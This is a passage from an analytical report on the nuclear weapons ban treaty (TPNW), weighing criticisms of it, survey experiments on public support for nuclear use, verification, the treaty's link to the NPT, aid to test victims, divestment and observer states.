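The objection that troubles Western governments most is that other states might not follow the first to disarm. Campaigners need elections, a free press and the right to organise. According to Williams, ICAN has 86 partner organisations in the United States, 57 in France and 31 in Britain, but only two in China and one in Russia. If the campaign succeeded where it is strongest, Britain and France might disarm while Russia, China and North Korea kept their weapons. Williams thinks this would weaken deterrence for American allies and could encourage Russia or China to use nuclear threats to expand. Her sources for the objection include *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, a 2020 essay by Harald Müller and Carmen Wunderlich.

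Kmentt answers that unequal pressure is "a natural function of democratic political systems" and has nothing to do with nuclear weapons or the TPNW. Democracies also argue more openly about human rights, and he expects progress on most issues to begin with them. This answers the complaint that campaigners single out democracies unfairly, but it is less convincing against the security objection, because a country that improves its human rights record does not usually become easier to threaten.

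Kjølv Egeland, a Norwegian scholar who studies the treaty, has a better answer. He thinks public pressure is as likely to make Western governments negotiate seriously with the other nuclear-armed states as to make them join the ban. The treaty would also let several armed states agree to join on the same day. But in either case the Russian and Chinese governments would have to want a deal, and the campaign has few ways to influence them.

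### The opening that the campaign gave up

Nine days after the vote, the American political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino criticised the ban on different grounds in *The nuclear weapons ban treaty*. They agree that the nuclear-weapon states have sometimes failed to live up to their disarmament pledge. But they argue that the humanitarian movement attracted rare energy and attention to the harm that nuclear weapons do, then directed them toward a treaty that nuclear-armed states would ignore.

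Sagan and Valentino would have preferred a campaign about accidents, theft, unauthorised launches, contaminated land and the possible effects of nuclear war on the climate. They thought all states should have been able to cooperate on these problems, because no government wants a nuclear accident, least of all on its own territory. The problems are also large. The United States was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year cleaning up after its weapons programme, and officials expected the total to reach $347 billion, more than the weapons had cost to make. It had also paid over $15 billion in compensation to nuclear workers and to people exposed to fallout from tests. Sagan and Valentino believed safety and environmental standards were far worse in most other nuclear-armed states.

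Ritchie replied a week later that governments can reduce nuclear risks and prohibit the weapons at the same time. The UN working group that recommended the ban had also recommended measures to reduce risk. He added that the treaty is a symptom of the division over disarmament rather than its cause. The Carnegie Endowment reported that Japan had warned, before the treaty was written, that proceeding without the nuclear-weapon states would "deepen the schism". But frustration with the slow pace of disarmament had already caused that schism.

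The two aims are harder to combine than this suggests. Ritchie himself insists that measures to reduce risk must be temporary and must not make the weapons seem more legitimate. Kmentt explains that the ban's supporters wanted to discuss the risks of having nuclear weapons at all, while the nuclear-weapon states wanted to discuss risks that might undermine deterrence. For example, better locks on warheads would satisfy the nuclear-weapon states, but campaigners may worry that the locks make permanent possession look safe.

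Sagan and Valentino were probably too optimistic about the nuclear-armed states, though. In 2023 Kazakhstan and Kiribati, which both have former test sites, proposed a General Assembly resolution on helping victims and cleaning up contaminated land. Britain, France, Russia and North Korea voted against it. In 2024 Britain, France and Russia also voted against the UN study of the effects of nuclear war. Both votes came after years of argument about the ban, so they don't show how these governments would have behaved in 2014, but they suggest cooperation on humanitarian harm was never as easy as Sagan and Valentino thought.

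Sagan and Valentino also dispute the treaty's legal basis, the claim in its preamble that any use of nuclear weapons would break the laws of war. They imagine a low-yield nuclear weapon used in 2001 against al-Qaeda's remote caves at Tora Bora in Afghanistan, which they think would have been extremely unwise but probably lawful, because few civilians were nearby. One lawful case is enough to refute a claim about "any use", and the International Court of Justice said in 1996 only that use would "generally" be unlawful. But governments can ban a weapon even if some uses of it would be lawful. An army could release poison gas on an isolated battlefield without harming civilians, yet almost every country has agreed to give up chemical weapons.

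Sagan and Valentino also worry that the ban will discourage work on the rules for using nuclear weapons. American guidance already forbids deliberately targeting civilians, and campaigners could have pressed other nuclear-armed states to adopt the same rule. They claim that discussing such rules becomes impossible once a treaty outlaws possession. This claim is too strong, because a government can demand abolition and still ask for safer targeting in the meantime, as opponents of the death penalty do when they campaign for fair trials.

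Their argument about stigma is more troubling for the ban's supporters. Research on tax evasion, heavy drinking and energy use has found that people tend to follow a rule if they believe others like them follow it. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states knows that none of the others complies with the ban. This is only an analogy, since states may not behave like taxpayers, but it suggests that a ban all nine openly reject could make refusal seem normal.

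### Who would check?

When the Netherlands voted against the treaty, its delegates said some provisions were impossible to verify, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*. Critics make separate complaints about verification, one about inspections in countries that have never had nuclear weapons and another about how anyone would confirm that a nuclear-armed state had destroyed its arsenal.

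Critics think the TPNW's negotiators missed a chance to make stronger inspections of non-nuclear countries compulsory. Iraq had a standard agreement with the IAEA but ran a secret bomb programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places so that they can look for undeclared activities. Most countries now have one in force, but the TPNW does not require it. Negotiators disagreed about this in 2017.

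Supporters reply that the treaty obliges members to keep the safeguards they had when it entered into force, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Ban Treaty* points out. A member that had an Additional Protocol by then therefore cannot return to weaker inspections. The NPT does not require the protocol either, so the ban does not lower the existing standard. Oddly, though, a former nuclear-armed state has to show that it has no undeclared material, while a member that has never had the weapons may be able to keep the older, weaker type of inspection.

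The harder problem is confirming that a country has disarmed. Ritchie says critics judge the treaty by an artificial standard, because the General Assembly asked for a prohibition and everyone understood that detailed verification would come later. Medact's *Majority of States Agree to Ban Nuclear Weapons at United Nations* defends settling the details with each nuclear-armed state as it joins, on the grounds that every case is different.

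South Africa offers some support for this approach. After it dismantled its six bombs, IAEA inspectors used old production records to check how much bomb material it had made. But its programme was small, and it wanted to convince the inspectors. In 1996 the United States published an account of all the plutonium it had produced or acquired since 1944. The amount in storage was 2.8 tonnes less than its records showed. Officials thought most of the gap came from measurement and bookkeeping errors. By the IAEA's standard of eight kilograms per bomb, the gap was equivalent to about 350 bombs. If a country cannot account for its own plutonium more precisely than that, inspectors would struggle to prove that it had hidden none.

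Any treaty for complete disarmament would face this difficulty, including one negotiated step by step. But it is fair to criticize the TPNW's members for making little progress on it. According to Williams, by autumn 2025 their scientific advisers' work on verification had mostly repeated the treaty's wording and outlined a flexible framework. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that, at the conference a year later, members were still stressing the need to advance a verification mechanism.

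### A ban that leaves the old order in place

Considine, a British scholar who observed the final negotiations in New York, thinks the ban is too timid. Considine (2019) argues in *Contests of legitimacy and value* that the campaign for the ban borrowed its logic from the campaign against landmines, and that this logic works better for landmines. If people come to see landmines as inhumane, they soon conclude that armies should not have them. Even the countries that stayed out of the landmine ban did not defend the weapon in principle.

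Nuclear weapons differ because governments can agree that using them would be horrifying and still value having them. Supporters of deterrence even describe the weapons as useful to own because they are too terrible to use. Considine draws on Ritchie's earlier work to give two reasons why possession seems legitimate despite the stigma. The five nuclear-weapon states treat the NPT as permission to have the weapons, and governments widely accept that a state may arm itself as it sees fit in a dangerous world. She thinks the ban treaty's supporters left both ideas largely unchallenged, and she finds evidence in two disputes over the ban's wording.

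One dispute was about the ban's relationship to the NPT. Under the May 2017 draft, the new treaty would not affect members' "rights and obligations" under the NPT. Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia and others objected that this might give the older treaty priority. The final version protects obligations under existing agreements only "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". Sweden, Switzerland and others then wanted to delete those words, which they thought might put the ban above the NPT. Austria, Brazil and South Africa refused, but assured everyone that the two treaties were complementary. Considine notes that all sides made a point of praising the NPT, even while writing a treaty that came out of frustration with it.

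The other argument was about Article 17, which lets a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". The chemical and biological weapons treaties have similar wording, but the landmine and cluster munitions treaties do not. Chile, Ghana, South Africa and others wanted to delete the clause, and Guatemala said it contradicted the purpose of the treaty. Palestine's delegate pointed out that nuclear-armed states justify their arsenals in much the same language. Most delegations in the room seemed to agree, but Algeria, Egypt, Iran, the Philippines and Sweden insisted on keeping a right to withdraw, and the clause stayed. Considine reads it as implying that a state might sometimes need nuclear weapons, even though the treaty declares them unacceptable under any circumstances.

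That may be reading too much into a compromise. Considine herself says such bargains are normal and do not show that this treaty is especially weak. A country might also want the right to withdraw without wanting nuclear weapons. Under the general law of treaties, states usually cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, and many governments dislike permanent commitments.

Her larger argument is harder to answer. She thinks the ban's supporters may have to stop lending legitimacy to the NPT if they want to make possession illegitimate. They could, for example, challenge its central place more openly or take less part in its meetings. She considers mass withdrawal from the NPT extreme, though the political theorist Thomas Doyle has defended it on moral grounds. Attendance at the NPT's preparatory meetings had risen since the ban appeared.

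Supporters of the ban have good reasons to hesitate before turning against the NPT. They present the ban as a way of carrying out the NPT's Article VI, and doing so would weaken that claim. It would also give the nuclear-armed states evidence for their complaint that the ban damages the older treaty. So far the members have kept to their original position that the two treaties are complementary, and they repeated it at the Review Conference.

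## Does evidence of bodily harm change what people support?

Both sides of the dispute over the TPNW make claims about public opinion. Supporters expect voters who learn what a detonation does to people to turn against the weapons and press their governments to give them up. Critics answer that the same voters would back a nuclear strike if it saved their own soldiers. Surveys give some support to both claims, partly because a person can oppose nuclear weapons in several ways:

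- disliking the idea of anyone using one;
- telling a pollster that the country should join a ban;
- keeping to that answer after hearing the government's case against the ban;
- voting, donating or lobbying because of it.

Researchers have good evidence that most people do the first two. Whether people keep to their answer seems to depend on the country, and there is little sign that many vote based on it.

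### Disapproval in principle, approval in a crisis

In June 2023 researchers asked 27,250 people in 24 countries whether the use of nuclear weapons can be morally justified. According to *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026), 45% strongly disagreed and another 20% somewhat disagreed. Strong disagreement ranged from 25% in India to 70% in Slovakia, with the United States at 38% and Germany at 61%.

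Yet 53% of the same sample would approve of the United States using nuclear weapons after a conventional attack on one of its allies. Since 65% had doubted that any use could be moral, at least 18% must have held that doubt and still approved. A majority in every country approved of nuclear retaliation if the attack on the ally was nuclear.

Nina Tannenwald and others call the aversion to using nuclear weapons a "taboo". Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) points out that a real taboo should not weaken when the benefits of breaking it rise. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this by giving Americans a story about an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria and varying how likely a nuclear or a conventional strike was to destroy it. About a fifth of participants preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally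 likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. Those who still objected seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies, a worry more about their own safety than about the victims.

The best-known experiment is reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) by Sagan and Valentino, who also criticised the ban that summer. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans a news story modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. In the story, Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran, which might kill 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 60% approved of dropping the bomb even if it killed 2 million civilians. Approval was almost the same when the death toll in the story was 100,000.

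Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that even more people approved of killing 100,000 Iranian civilians with conventional bombs than approved of the nuclear strike. So the problem was weak concern for foreign civilians, whatever the weapon. Most of those who favoured the nuclear strike said the Iranian people were partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government.

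Ordinary polls had suggested that Americans were becoming more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In August 1945, 85% approved of the atomic bombings, but by 2015, 46% thought they had been right. Respondents to those polls didn't have to choose between the lives of foreign civilians and those of American soldiers.

Later experiments found similar attitudes elsewhere, though Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found less support for nuclear use in Britain than in the United States, France or Israel. Schwartz (2024) tested whether people judge nuclear use more strictly when another country is responsible. According to Lawfare, respondents were no stricter with allies and partners than with their own government, and support ranged from 37% to 54%. None of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons, which probably made a strike look safer.

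Support can also be very low. In a 2018 crisis simulation, 85% of Japanese participants would not support an American nuclear strike on North Korea even after a North Korean nuclear attack on Japan. Five years later, in the 24-country survey, most Japanese respondents approved of American nuclear retaliation on behalf of an ally. Support may have grown, but the two results are hard to compare because the simulation described a nearby war and the survey asked one general question. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports experiments run since 2019 on variations of the Iran story, concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear use and that their views depend heavily on the context and the individual.

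### What a description of the victims changes

In 2018 Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells ran two experiments on representative samples of Americans. In one, some participants received vivid information about what conventional and nuclear attacks do to people and cities. In the other, some received information about the risk of nuclear retaliation. According to a summary by the War Prevention Initiative, a peace organisation, both kinds of information made people less likely to support a nuclear strike.

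Participants who read the description of human harm also felt more sympathy for the civilians and were less likely to hold them responsible for their government's actions. Most supporters of the strike on Iran had justified it by blaming civilians in this way. Raising the death toll in the Iran story from 100,000 to 2 million had barely affected approval, whereas describing the injuries lowered support in this experiment. The two studies used different materials, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports the Oslo conference organisers' decision to put doctors and survivors in front of diplomats instead of relying on casualty totals.

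Koch and Wells still call the taboo fragile, because without the vivid information large numbers of Americans, sometimes a majority, were willing to approve a strike. Participants were also more willing to support a strike when the president decided than when they had to decide themselves. Some of the sympathy may have been self-interested, since people who read about burned cities also thought about their own. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery found that reminding people of the legal and ethical rules against attacking civilians also lowered support for bombing a city in the Iran scenario.

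More importantly for the TPNW, Koch and Wells measured approval of a strike, so their result does not show whether descriptions of injury also turn people against possessing nuclear weapons.

A questionnaire experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of hearing a survivor in person. A twenty-minute talk by Setsuko Thurlow may affect people much more, and for longer, than a paragraph on a screen. But people who come to hear a survivor usually care about the subject already, so comparing them with everyone else would not isolate the effect of the testimony. A fair test would randomly assign people to hear either a survivor or a talk of the same length on something else, then ask for their views again some months later.

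### How firmly people support the ban

In the 24-country survey, large majorities in every country supported the TPNW. Support was about 75% in umbrella states and 77% in non-nuclear countries without an ally's protection. A campaigner in Berlin or Warsaw can therefore truthfully say that most people there support the treaty.

But the question was easy to agree with. It described the TPNW as a United Nations treaty "which seeks to ban all nuclear weapons worldwide", and most people would probably like all nine nuclear-armed states to disarm. Respondents did not have to say whether they would give up an ally's nuclear protection while Russia or North Korea kept its arsenal. In the same survey, 48% of Poles, 37% of Belgians and 69% of South Koreans would approve of their own country building nuclear weapons. In Mexico and Nigeria, whose governments have joined the TPNW, 41% and 56% would approve.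 Some respondents may want other countries to disarm but their own to have a deterrent, while others may prefer disarmament but want a deterrent as long as disarmament looks impossible.

In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested how firm support for the treaty is with a sample of 1,219 Americans. Some saw US government criticisms of the treaty, and others learned that members of a social group opposed it. About 65% of Americans supported eliminating nuclear weapons through the TPNW, but all the messages reduced support. The two most effective messages, that the treaty would harm security and that it was a weak institution, each cut support by nearly 20 percentage points, to below half.

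The government's messages had little effect on how participants felt about nuclear weapons in general, but they persuaded some that this treaty was a bad way to get rid of the weapons. Persuading people of this is easier than making them favor nuclear weapons, and it is all a government needs if it wants to stay out of the treaty.

Daarstad, Park and Balogh re-examined the experiment in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons replied in *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, where they maintained that such messages can considerably weaken American support for the treaty.

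The same three researchers got a very different result in Japan. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, surveyed 1,333 people and divided them at random into five groups. One group answered straight away whether Japan should join, and 75% said yes. Each of the other groups first read one of these arguments:

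- the treaty might undermine the American nuclear umbrella;
- it has no effective way to verify disarmament;
- it might damage the NPT;
- 74% of other respondents opposed it (which was untrue, as the researchers explained afterwards).

Support was between 72% and 75% in every group. Each group had about 270 people, so a difference of less than roughly seven points would not have been statistically significant. The study may therefore have missed a small effect of the arguments, but it would almost certainly have detected a 20-point fall.

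Japanese schoolchildren have listened to hibakusha, the survivors of the atomic bombings, for decades, while most Americans have never met one. If this testimony makes opposition to nuclear weapons durable, researchers should expect to see the effect in Japan.

There are other explanations. The survey ran from 9 to 12 August 2019, starting on the anniversary of the Nagasaki bombing, when Japanese news extensively covers memorial services. A poll by NHK, the public broadcaster, put support for joining lower, at 65.9%. In another of Baron's studies, Japanese participants also resisted persuasion about nuclear energy, while Americans changed their minds about both energy and weapons. This suggests the difference may have less to do with testimony about the bombings than with a broader Japanese distrust of nuclear technology, or with how people in the two countries respond to arguments in surveys.

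### From opinion to votes

Japan also shows that firm public opinion can have little effect on policy. Among supporters of the Liberal Democratic Party, which led the government that rejected the treaty, 72% wanted Japan to join, but they still supported the party. APLN's *Grappling with the TPNW* reports that in 2021, 71% of the public favoured joining, compared with only 28% of the members of the Diet, Japan's parliament.

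Divisions among campaigners may be part of the problem. *Why did the Japanese Antinuclear Movement Fail to Contribute to the Treaty* (Koike and Wang, 2023) examines a movement with a long history of splits. The most damaging came in the 1960s, when Communists and Socialists disagreed over whether to condemn Soviet nuclear tests as well as American ones and ended up with separate national organisations. Dutch campaigners, who did unite behind a petition, got their government to join the treaty negotiations, but it did not vote in favour.

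Politicians seem to take notice of public opinion on nuclear questions when it is very one-sided. For *Atomic responsiveness* (2025), Smetana, Sukin and colleagues surveyed 103 British parliamentarians, 406 British government employees and 420 American ones between October 2024 and January 2025. Participants imagined advising their president or prime minister after Iran had killed thousands of people with chemical weapons. Some read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that 81% opposed it.

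| Who answered | Likely to advise a nuclear strike if the public opposed it | Likely to advise it if the public supported it |
|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |

The result for parliamentarians fell just short of statistical significance, probably because there were so few of them. In a second scenario, where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, public opinion made a smaller difference of 9 to 11 points, and only the result for British government employees was statistically significant.

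The experiment gives the treaty's supporters some hope, since it suggests that officials do not ignore the public even on nuclear strikes. It could also worry them, because a public that demanded a strike would make one more likely. But the researchers did not ask about joining a treaty. Participants also saw the poll during an imaginary crisis that the whole country would have been following. A minister deciding whether to join the TPNW is under much less pressure.

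### Why umbrella governments have stayed out

A government that wants to be re-elected cares less about how many people support the treaty than about how many would change their vote over it. Suppose that 75 of every 100 voters want to join, but only two would desert the government for refusing, while four would desert it for weakening the alliance. Joining would then lose the government two votes on balance, although three-quarters of the public would approve. These numbers are invented, but *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* does treat nuclear policy as an issue the public seldom thinks about, and notes that people rarely have fixed preferences on such issues. Baron and colleagues add that most umbrella states have little public debate about nuclear weapons, with Japan as an exception.

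Voters also have few politicians to follow. In the United States, as Williams points out, both Republicans and Democrats favour the step-by-step approach, so a voter who likes the treaty hears no prominent politician defend it and has no major candidate to support on the issue. Because the parties agree, poll support for the treaty is also largely untested. If a NATO government seriously considered joining, opponents would spend months arguing that the treaty endangered the alliance, which was one of the arguments that worked best on Americans in the 2022 experiment. NATO has already committed itself to "raising the nuclear IQ" of its publics, that is, explaining the value of deterrence to them.

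Russia's invasion of Ukraine made that argument much easier. In Finland, polls by the broadcaster Yle put support for joining NATO at 53% in the week of the invasion and 76% by May 2022. Many Finns and Swedes favoured disarmament, yet their leaders persuaded them to join a nuclear alliance. In Germany, earlier polls had usually found a majority for removing American nuclear bombs, but a June 2022 poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 52% wanted them to stay and 39% wanted them removed. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russian opinion on using nuclear weapons was stable after the invasion, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*. The war therefore does not seem to have made ordinary Russians keener on using them, but European voters are afraid of what the Russian government might do.

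Russia's nuclear threats appear to have affected people's choices about their own protection more than their opinion of a ban. The 24-country survey took place 16 months into the war, after repeated threats, and three-quarters of people in umbrella states still supported the TPNW. The survey has no earlier round for comparison, so support may have been higher before. A German could consistently support a worldwide ban on nuclear weapons in one poll and, in another, support keeping the American bombs until that ban exists.

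## What the treaty has done without nuclear-armed states

Joining the TPNW has required little change from most of its members. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor found that 152 of the world's 197 states acted in line with all the treaty's prohibitions in 2025, although only 99 had joined or signed by the end of that year. It listed 43 states whose conduct conflicted with the treaty, none of which was a party.

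A record without violations is weak evidence that the treaty works. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned that governments often comply with treaties because the treaties require only what those governments would have done anyway. Mongolia, for example, declared itself free of nuclear weapons in 1992 and joined the ban in 2021. Supporters who credit the treaty with an achievement have to show that it would not have happened without the treaty.

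### Laws at home

Article 5 requires each member to use legal and administrative measures, including criminal penalties, to stop anyone under its jurisdiction from doing what the treaty forbids. Ireland passed a Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Act in 2019, clearly because of the treaty, and ratified the treaty the following year. Other members had similar laws long before the treaty. New Zealand's nuclear-free zone act dates from 1987, and Austria banned nuclear weapons from its territory by constitutional law in 1999.

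National laws matter most for the clause on assistance. An Irish engineering firm is more likely to be offered a contract for a missile component than to build a bomb, and if it accepted, a prosecutor would need a national offence to charge it with. Parliaments also have to decide what counts as assistance. The Monitor counts owning part of a nuclear-arms company, but a government that disagrees can write a narrower law.

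Membership also makes a policy harder to reverse. If a future Austrian government wanted an ally's nuclear protection, it would first have to give twelve months' notice and leave the treaty, probably after a public argument. This may be the treaty's most reliable legal effect, but it will be visible only if a member considers changing its policy.

### Could the ban bind states that reject it?

The 152 states that keep to the prohibitions may not supply the general practice that a rule of customary international law needs, because nearly all of them had already promised in the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons. In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice held that when states are only carrying out a treaty they have joined, their conduct does not show that a rule binds everyone else.

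In the same judgment, the court said that a treaty rule can quickly become customary law only if practice is extensive and virtually uniform, and includes the states whose interests the rule specially affects. The nuclear-armed states are obvious candidates. Kazakhstan and Kiribati could argue that a ban also specially affects countries where others tested their bombs. Even if a court agreed, practice would be far from uniform, because 42 states (nine with their own nuclear weapons and 33 relying on an ally's) base their defence on the weapons. In 1996, the court thought that a belief in the illegality of nuclear use was beginning to form, but that many states' continued reliance on deterrence was preventing a customary rule.

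If a customary rule did form, the nuclear-weapon states would probably be exempt as persistent objectors. According to conclusions the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2018, a persistent objector must object clearly while the rule is forming, make its objection known to other states and maintain it. The United States, Britain and France objected on the day of the vote. In October 2018, Russia and China joined them in stating that the treaty would not bind the five and did not contribute to customary law.

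A state cannot exempt itself from a peremptory norm, a rule like the prohibition of genocide that allows no exceptions, by persistently objecting to it. But a rule becomes peremptory only if a very large and representative majority of states accepts it as such, and the ban lacks that support while most of Europe and every nuclear-armed state reject it. A customary rule against using nuclear weapons would be easier to establish than one against possessing them, because the laws of war already forbid most conceivable uses. On possession, the lawyers who doubt that the treaty can bind states outside it have the better argument.

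### 140 supporters and 44 opponents

The Monitor counted 140 states as supporters of the treaty in 2025, two more than the year before, and 44 as opponents. The supporters were made up as follows:

| Position at the end of 2025 | States |
|---|---|
| Parties | 74 |
| Signatories that had not ratified | 25 |
| Other supporters, judged by their votes in the UN General Assembly | 41 |
| Opponents | 44 |
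| Neither | 13 |

Daily Sabah's figure of 47 opponents may be a mistake, since 47 is the number of European states in the Monitor's report. The Monitor is not neutral, because Austria's foreign ministry pays for it and ICAN staff contribute to it. But it bases these categories on signatures and recorded votes, which anyone can check.

Support is strong everywhere except Europe. Every African state supports the treaty, and over 74% of states in the Americas are parties. In Europe, 33 of 47 states voted against it in the General Assembly in 2025. Only Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Malta and San Marino have joined, and Liechtenstein has signed. Europe has 29 of the 33 umbrella states, so opposition mostly follows alliances. The survey of 24 countries showed that Europeans are no less worried about nuclear weapons than other people.

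It is unclear how much of this support the treaty created. The total of 140 governments is higher than the 122 that voted for the text in 2017, but the two numbers measure different things. Dozens of governments were absent in 2017, and some of them would probably have voted yes. Voting for an annual resolution also commits a government to very little, and the 41 "other supporters" have not signed the treaty, which has been open for signature since September 2017. The Monitor reports that several of them have started the domestic process of joining.

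The count also gives every state the same weight. Nearly half of the world's people live in the nine nuclear-armed states, so a majority of governments may not represent a majority of people. Supporters can reply that international law has always given states equal weight, and that the nuclear-armed states do not object when this favours them.

Ghana was the only state to become a party in 2025. The Monitor compares this pace with the early years of the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention, which took decades to approach universal membership. The comparison is fair on numbers, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promoted both of those treaties from the start and pressed others to join, while the TPNW's supporters have to recruit members despite opposition from the nuclear powers.

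American behaviour suggests that the number of states joining the treaty matters somewhat. In October 2020, when the treaty was a few ratifications short of entering into force, the United States wrote to governments that had joined, told them they had made a strategic error and urged them to withdraw. None did. Washington probably would not have written if it thought the treaty had no effect, although it may have been more worried about divisions within the NPT than about its own arsenal.

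### Help for people the weapons have harmed

The duties to victims in Articles 6 and 7 do not depend on the nuclear-armed states joining, so members could have made progress on them. *Preparing for the First Review Conference*, a 2026 report by Laura Rose Brown for the British research group BASIC, treats these articles as a key test of the treaty's credibility and warns members against valuing procedure above tangible results.

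So far, the treaty's members have done mostly procedural work. They set up an informal working group, which Kazakhstan and Kiribati co-chair, and met often in 2025. The Monitor strongly supports the treaty but concludes that concrete progress on the ground "remains limited".

Kazakhstan has the longest record of helping victims, but most of it is older than the treaty. In 1992, a year after the Semipalatinsk test site closed, it passed a law on benefits for people harmed by Soviet testing, and it has recognised more than a million people as affected. In 2023, after joining the TPNW, it passed a law on managing the contaminated land. The treaty may have encouraged this law, but the contamination already gave Kazakhstan enough reason to pass it.

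Kiribati shows more clearly why the treaty requires international assistance. Britain and the United States tested bombs on two of its islands, Malden and Kiritimati, between 1957 and 1962. Kiribati has fewer than 150,000 people, spread over an area of ocean larger than India, and it cannot pay for a thorough study of their health or of the islands' soil and water. It still has the first duty to act, and the treaty does not set an amount other members must contribute.

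A proposed international trust fund is supposed to solve this problem. Members agreed in 2022 to study its feasibility, and by September 2026 they had a draft outline, according to *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (川崎, 2026), a preview of the Review Conference by the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki. On 3 December, the day before the conference ended, they were still discussing whether to create the fund. The UN's disarmament office told the broadcaster Voice of America that members had not decided who could receive help and would need several more months to agree on the fund's rules even if they created it (조, *유엔 군축 고위대표 “북한 추가 핵실험 배제 못 해”…CTBT 비준·NPT 복귀 촉구*).

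Voice of America had asked about survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki who live in South Korea, which is not a party. Japan isn't a party either, so Article 6 gives nobody a duty to care for most of the hibakusha, although the treaty's preamble names them. Members could open the fund to victims anywhere, but that would greatly increase the number of claims, and South Korea and Japan can both afford to look after their own survivors. Limiting the fund to members would direct the money to places like Kiribati and give other affected countries a reason to join. The Monitor counts 15 states that nuclear testing has directly affected, several of them nuclear-armed.

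Much of the compensation for test victims comes from states outside the treaty. In July 2025, after years of lobbying by communities in New Mexico and elsewhere, the US Congress revived and widened its scheme for people exposed to nuclear tests and uranium mining. During the Review Conference, the French National Assembly voted to expand support for people harmed by French tests in Algeria and French Polynesia, according to ICAN. ICAN's French branch had campaigned on the issue, but so had Polynesian politicians and veterans' groups, some of them since long before 2017. It would be hard to show that the treaty changed either outcome.

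The treaty can more plausibly take credit for the General Assembly's resolutions on the legacy of nuclear weapons, since the chairs of its working group proposed the first one, in 2023. More than 160 of the UN's 193 members voted for it, so at least ten governments that oppose the ban must have supported it. ICAN's *At the UN* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan and Kiribati, together with South Africa and the Marshall Islands, again made the case for disarmament and for test victims at the General Assembly in September 2026. The resolutions on the nuclear legacy do not themselves fund medical care for victims.

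### Investors

Some investors, such as the Belgian bank KBC, cited the treaty when they stopped financing companies that make nuclear weapons. In January 2018 ABP, the pension fund for Dutch civil servants and one of the largest in Europe, said it would sell its holdings in such companies. It referred to changes in society, including at the international level, which may have meant the vote to adopt the treaty six months earlier.

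Other investors had acted much earlier. Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded several companies in January 2006 for helping to produce nuclear weapons, under ethical guidelines that already treated the weapons as inhumane. In 2022 ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX listed 101 financial institutions with policies against such investment and considered 59 of those policies comprehensive. The treaty cannot explain all of these exclusions, and an investor that mentions it may have had other reasons too.

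The total amount invested has not fallen. ICAN and PAX reported in 2025 that 260 institutions held about $514 billion in shares and bonds of 24 companies involved in nuclear weapons. Their 2013 survey found 298 institutions and $314 billion. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the methods changed and the prices of defence shares rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine. The figures also count an investor's whole holding in a company, though these companies do much other business and an investor may hold Boeing for its airliners. The modest decline in the number of investors is consistent with some stigma, but the companies have had no trouble raising money.

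The contractors also depend less on investors than on government customers. ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent more than $100 billion on their nuclear weapons in 2024. Divestment would affect an arsenal only if it made capital so expensive that contractors refused the work or governments could not afford their prices, and there is no sign of either.

European policy has recently moved the other way. In June 2025, to help defence companies find investors, the European Commission proposed that its rules on sustainable investment single out only "prohibited weapons", meaning landmines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons. Supporters of the TPNW had hoped that banks would treat nuclear weapons like the others on that list, since treaties now ban them all. The Commission evidently did not consider the TPNW, which most EU members reject, a reason to include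 nuclear weapons.

### Allies who came to watch

States outside the treaty may attend its meetings as observers. They can speak but not vote, and attending commits them to nothing. Several American allies have attended.

| State | Vienna, June 2022 | New York, late 2023 | New York, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belgium | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | No |
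| Netherlands | Yes | No | No |
| Norway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan | No | No | No |

When the German and Norwegian governments formed in 2021, they promised to observe the treaty's first meeting. Both did so in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and despite their allies' unease. This is some of the better evidence that the treaty can influence politics in an umbrella state. Campaigners had persuaded political parties, the parties put the demand into a government programme, and ministers carried it out.

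Germany told the Vienna meeting that it could not join the treaty because membership would conflict with its position in NATO. In the same year it decided to buy American F-35 aircraft, partly so that its air force could keep carrying American nuclear bombs. By March 2025 Germany considered even observing inappropriate, citing the security situation created by Russia's war. Norway's foreign minister at the time was Espen Barth Eide, who had opened the first humanitarian conference in Oslo twelve years earlier.

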